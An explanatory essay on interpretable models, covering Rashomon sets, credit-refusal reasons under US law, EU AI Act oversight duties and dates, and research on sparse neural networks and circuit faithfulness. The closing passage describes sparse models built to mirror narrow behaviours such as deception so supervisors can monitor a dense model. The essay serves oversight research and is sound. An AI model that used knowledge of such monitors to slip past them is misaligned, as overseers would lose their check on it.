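A Rashomon set lets the lender choose, among equally accurate trees, one whose conditions are hard to fake but possible to improve honestly. After publishing the tree, the lender has to check whether it still predicts well, because its accuracy was measured on past applicants who didn't know the rule.

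### A small model can predict the wrong thing

A postcode in a seven-leaf tree is easy to notice, and a supervisor can ask whether it stands in for race. The outcome the model predicts can also be a bad proxy, but reading the tree's conditions won't reveal that.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a large example in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

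A scorecard trained to predict costs could have the same fault, even if every item on it were a reasonable medical fact. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of illness. Similarly, someone supervising a recidivism score has to ask whether "reoffended" means a new crime, a new arrest or a return to prison. A bad proxy is easier to notice in a small model, but somebody still has to compare the model's results with the outcome that matters.

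### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants the right to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must do more than state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

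The commentary describes a way to find these reasons for a scoring system. If a lender requires 70 points and rejects an applicant with 50, it can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average points of people who only just qualified.

| Item | Applicant | Average for people who just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 | 14 | 9 |
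| Debts as a share of income | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Income | 20 | 12 | −8 |

The main reasons are missed payments and a short credit history. Income is not a reason, because the applicant scored above average on it.

The law does not require lenders to use a sparse model. A lender with a black-box model can use a post hoc method to produce reasons, but it also has to show that the explanation matches the model, whereas a lender with a scorecard can calculate the reasons directly from the points. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. That statement was guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the Act itself imposes the duty.

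### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state its accuracy, its limitations and any known circumstances that could create risks. These duties appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, which includes this year's changes.

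Article 14 covers human oversight. The developer has to supply the system in such a way that supervisors can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case
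- stop the system safely

A small decision tree could make most of these easier, but neither article requires one. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which leaves room for black-box models with post hoc explanations. It also requires that supervisors be able to override the system, but it doesn't require evidence that their overrides improve decisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan officer could answer with the applicant's path through a decision tree,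 but would also have to say what part the tree played, because the path alone would be misleading if the officer had overridden the tree.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
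| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The deadline for public authorities matters because the Act otherwise exempts most older systems. A private lender's model that is already in use before the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that replaces its tree every year may therefore have to decide whether a new tree counts as such a change.

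The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The new regulation doesn't amend Article 86 or list it among the postponed parts, so the general date of August 2026 seems to apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that a person refused a loan today has no right to an explanation yet.

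Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. Only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. That standard concerns quality management. Developers who follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. Until the others are ready, a lender has no such standard for judging whether a 50-leaf tree, or a black box with post hoc explanations, is "sufficiently transparent".

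European data protection law already gives people some rights of this kind. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask how an automated decision used their data. A company may be able to meet this requirement by telling the person how different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complex formula. A lender can read that information directly from a scorecard. In the example above, the applicant needed 20 more points, and a clean payment record might have supplied 14 of them.

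### Should the law require interpretable models?

None of these rules requires a lender to choose a readable model over an equally accurate one that is harder to read. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist who led investigations at the organisation AlgorithmWatch from 2019 to 2026, argued for such a requirement in his newsletter, Gargant'IA, on 25 November 2026. *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the main passages.

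Kayser-Bril, crediting Rudin, argues that a black box is no longer one if its explanations are always right, and that nobody can trust the explanations if they are sometimes wrong. He adds that some researchers have responded by studying how to make people trust black boxes, which is different from making them trustworthy. Lawmakers could instead require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

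The first step of this argument is too strong. An explanation that is right for 98% of applicants could still help an auditor find a bad rule that affects thousands of people. It is much less useful to a single rejected applicant, who can't tell whether they are among the other 2%. So the argument is stronger for individual decisions than for checking a whole system.

The commercial point is plausible, partly because a company can't easily keep charging for a rule that customers can copy from one page. But hospitals use 2HELPS2B, which researchers developed and published. Public bodies could pay to find and test such models, even if nobody would pay for the finished scorecard.

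The hardest part of such a law would be defining equal performance. On the FICO loan data, the 7-leaf tree was about 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the best black-box model, so the lender could keep the black box under a tolerance of half a point but not under a tolerance of one point. The two-layer additive model was more accurate than any of the black boxes, so whether the lender could keep the black box also depends on whether a regulator accepts that larger model as interpretable.

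Someone would also have to search for the readable model, and a company that prefers its black box has little reason to search well. It could fit one CART tree and report that the tree did worse. In 2019, Rudin suggested a milder rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. For small trees, a regulator with access to the data could check such a report by running its own search. Methods such as PRAXIS have reduced the computation enough to make this realistic, at least for tabular data.

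## Does the argument carry over to neural networks?

A regulator can check a lender's small decision tree by listing the other good trees, but nobody can list all the good alternatives to a neural network that recognises images or writes text. Many image and text problems are also nearly noiseless, which gives less reason to expect a simple model to do well, and Rudin does not claim that simple models are equally accurate on them. Researchers have still looked for simpler networks that perform as well as ordinary ones, and have had some success with small networks.

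A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and often replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called its activation, goes on to the next layer.

Very different weights can give exactly the same model. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with their connections, every prediction stays the same, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ equivalent orderings. A large collection of good weight settings may therefore contain few different models, so comparing the networks' predictions is more informative than comparing their weights.

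We also learn less from a network's sparsity than from a tree's. Each condition in a lender's tree concerns a named feature, such as income. A network with 100 million weights would still have a million left after 99% were set to zero, and these would connect neurons that have no names.

### Sampling a set that nobody can list

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) say that listing the whole Rashomon set is infeasible for networks with several layers. They mention three ways to sample it instead, which differ in how much computation they need and which networks they are likely to miss.

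Retraining from different random starts, as Breiman did 100 times, can produce networks that solve the problem in different ways. But each network requires a full training run, and the method finds only the kinds of network that training tends to produce. Ordinary training does not reward zero weights, so it is unlikely to find a sparse network even if a good one exists.

Weight perturbation starts from a trained network and changes its weights to shift a prediction as far as possible while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. It is well suited to checking whether one applicant's result could have been different. But the search usually stays near its starting point, so it can miss good networks that work differently.

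Dropout takes much less computation. It switches off random neurons in a trained network while the network makes predictions, and each combination of switched-off neurons counts as a new network. All these networks share the original's weights, so the method misses any network with different weights. The analyst also has to check that each new network is still accurate enough to belong to the Rashomon set.

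Baltz and colleagues drew 5,000 networks at each of ten dropout rates. When the task was to predict whether people had moved home and the dropout rate was low, no sampled network disagreed with the reference about more than a tiny share of people. Yet between 40% and 100% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one network. This can happen with so many samples. If each of 5,000 networks disagreed with the reference about a random 0.1% of people, over 99% of people would get at least one conflicting prediction. Ambiguity estimated this way depends heavily on the number of samples, so it is hard to compare with the ambiguity of a complete set of trees.

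None of these methods looks for simple networks in particular. To find those, researchers have to restrict the set or change the training.

### Removing bad prototypes from an image classifier

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the problem manageable by varying only a network's last layer. They worked with ProtoPNets, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples called prototypes. Such a network might identify a bird by the resemblance between its wing and a wing in a training picture. It works in three stages:

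1. A large network, called the backbone, turns each part of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. The prototype layer measures how closely any part of the picture matches each prototype.
3. The last layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

If the first two stages stay fixed, the last stage is a form of logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped. The last-stage weights that give a low loss then form an approximate ellipsoid, as they do for additive models.

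Storing the ellipsoid can still take a lot of memory. With 200 bird species and ten prototypes per species, connecting every prototype to every species takes 400,000 weights, and the table that describes the ellipsoid's shape takes up 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype affect only its own species' score, which leaves 2,000 weights and a table of 16 megabytes. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.)

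A user who dislikes a prototype can have the program set its weight to zero. This limits the choice of weights to a flat slice through the ellipsoid, and the program adjusts the other weights to stay within it. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the program warns that it can't remove the prototype without leaving the set. Each removal took at most a few seconds.

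To test this with users, the researchers added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species, and the network learned to rely on them. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, people removed about 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation, and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. An earlier method that retrains the network needed 94 minutes of computation to remove the same prototypes. Retraining just the last layer took about eight minutes and reduced accuracy by about as much, but did not guarantee that the unwanted prototypes stayed out. The squares were easy to see and people knew what to look for, so the study tests the editing tool more than people's ability to find unexpected faults.

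In a second test, on pictures of skin lesions, the researchers removed 9 of a network's 21 prototypes because those 9 were not based on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program blocked the removal of a tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

This model is simpler and equally accurate, but only its last layer became simpler. The backbone is as large as before, and a user can see which two patches the network treats as similar but not why. The set also leaves out every network with a different backbone, so a good network might exist that doesn't need the tenth prototype.

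### Training language models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the whole network sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

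The researchers started training with ordinary, dense networks. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

To see whether this made the networks easier to understand, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They froze as many parts as possible, such as individual neurons, at their average activation. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. Its size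 was the number of non-zero weights connecting its parts.

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another had a positive or negative activation depending on the mark's type, and an attention head copied the type to the place where the quotation had to close.

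The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. To detect nested lists, one model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. That average falls as a list gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

A sparse network can match a dense one, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense network of similar ability, partly because computer chips process solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Setting more weights to zero also makes the predictions worse if the network's total size stays fixed. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights can improve both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero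 weights.

### Small circuits and unreadable weights

A small circuit is convincing only if the full network uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with three tasks in English and mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse models too. Drori also tried a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit for this task that was over 95% accurate and had about 30 parts, while the circuit for a sensible task about pronouns had about ten. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

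In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun whether a sentence mentioned two people of the same sex or of opposite sexes. Drori searched for circuits using only the opposite-sex sentences, and many of those circuits failed completely on the same-sex ones. Drori had frozen unused parts of the model at zero instead of at their average values, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful to the full model. These results cast doubt on the method used to find circuits, not on sparse training itself.

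Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, noted where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted the weight as interpretable if the rule held reliably on new text. About 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly helped, but about 85% of the sampled weights still had no short rule that worked.

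Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are non-zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active for any token. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and use the description to guess which passages activated it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance would be 50%.

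This comes closest to the comparison that matters for a Rashomon set, because the two models predicted equally well. The sparse model's individual neurons were easier to understand, but it was a bigger model, with eight times as many neurons in those blocks.

### Searching along a ridge of equal loss

*Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (Udell, Park and NickyP, 2022), a forum post about a research project that lasted a week and a half, proposed using the shape of the Rashomon set. Large networks have many spare weights, so it may be possible to move from one good network to another in small steps without raising the loss. The researchers called this connected region a ridge. They argued that small steps at constant loss could not replace a network's inner workings, so all networks on the ridge would share a "skeleton" of essential parts, and the sparsest one would explain all the others.

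They trained two networks to sort small pictures into ten classes, then continued training with the same kind of penalty as the lasso, which pushes many weights towards zero. Finally, they deleted all weights smaller than a threshold of up to 0.05. The resulting networks were sparser and about as accurate as before.

If both networks had shrunk to the same underlying structure, they should also have responded alike to unfamiliar images. The researchers tested them on handwritten digits, which neither had seen in training, and compared their outputs on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Most pairs scored above 0.6, but the networks showed no clear sign of becoming the same. The researchers concluded that at least one of their assumptions was wrong.

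In the comments, Charlie Steiner explained how the argument could fail. A network could use its spare neurons to build a second solution, then gradually turn that one on while turning the first one off. Suppose solutions A and B both predict well, and the network's output is

(1 − t) × A + t × B

As t rises from 0 to 1, the network moves smoothly from A to B. With the usual loss functions, the mixture's loss never exceeds the larger of the two solutions' losses. A and B lie on the same ridge but have different inner workings. Park, who co-wrote the post, agreed that this could happen.

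The objection means that a sparse network found by searching a ridge may not explain how the original network works, though it could still be used in place of the original.

### Describing a dense model with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder describes a dense network without replacing it. Researchers use one because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder takes the list of activations x at one point in the model and turns it into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises

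‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry in h is a feature, which might be active only in text about cakes, for instance.

The language model still makes its predictions with all its dense weights, so the autoencoder is a kind of post hoc explanation. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the advantage of sparse weights is that we can be certain the interactions between a model's parts really are sparse, and that a downside is having to train a new model.

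Korznikov and colleagues could check an autoencoder's features because they knew which neurons produced their sparse model's activations. The feature closest to each neuron's true output direction had an average similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce what a layer does to its input, reached 0.71.

Transcoders can mislead too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy example in which a transcoder that spans several layers represents a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. This description matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model works. In some cases, a separate description may not be needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's own neurons can describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's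 features.

### Are more interpretable autoencoders more useful?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and predict where it would be active. They scored usefulness by steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes. If the feature stands for cakes, for example, the text should mention cakes, stay fluent and follow the user's instructions.

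The autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of about 0.30, so if you picked two autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one was better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders, but the scores had no clear link among those with hundreds of active features per token.

The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions. Steering improved a lot, but the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement was about −0.07. They interpret this as a wider gap between interpretability and usefulness. But an autoencoder that starts with a low steering score can improve by a large percentage and still end up with a lower score than others. The first result is therefore better evidence that interpretability and usefulness are only weakly related, at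 least for steering.

### Sparse concepts can be wrong

Concept bottleneck models are designed to be readable. To identify a bird, the network first scores concepts such as "red bill" or "grey breast", then predicts the species from those scores. Sparse versions use only a few concepts for each picture, which makes their explanations short.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) checked whether the concepts were correct, using bird pictures that people had labelled with 312 attributes. Two of their models had similar accuracy and sparsity.

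| | Concepts from a general image-and-text model | Concepts from a model trained on the attribute labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Concepts inactive per picture | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Active concepts that were correct | 18.2% | 53.8% |

The first model used about 14 concepts per picture, but only two or three were correct. It could still identify the species because a wrong concept can encode some other pattern that helps the prediction. Someone who checked only accuracy and sparsity would have rated the two models about equally.

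Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 pictures and asked whether the model had probably identified the bird correctly. A model's average trust rating correlated strongly with the share of its concepts that were correct (0.94), but its correlation with sparsity was weaker (0.63) and not statistically significant. Judging by the published statistics, they compared only eight models, so these correlations are uncertain. Trust is different from understanding, and they do not report how often people's judgments were right.

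### How far are large models from equal accuracy?

The seven-leaf tree for the FICO loan data nearly matched the best black-box model, though tabular foundation models have since widened the average gap on other tabular datasets. Researchers have no comparable result for large language models. The sparse transformers matched small dense models trained on Python code or children's stories, but people could interpret only parts of them.

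The argument from noise offers little help with large language models, because it weakens as data grow and these models learn from enormous amounts of text. More computation may help, since larger sparse models balanced ability and readability better. But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights in total.

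Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, but they think sparse training will probably never be as efficient as dense training. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, faster chips and better training would not produce an equally capable readable model.

They suggest the more modest goal of training a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. In early tests, they trained sparse models alongside a small dense one, with connections that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect.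 The dense model would still make the decisions, so supervisors would have to check that the sparse model describes it correctly.
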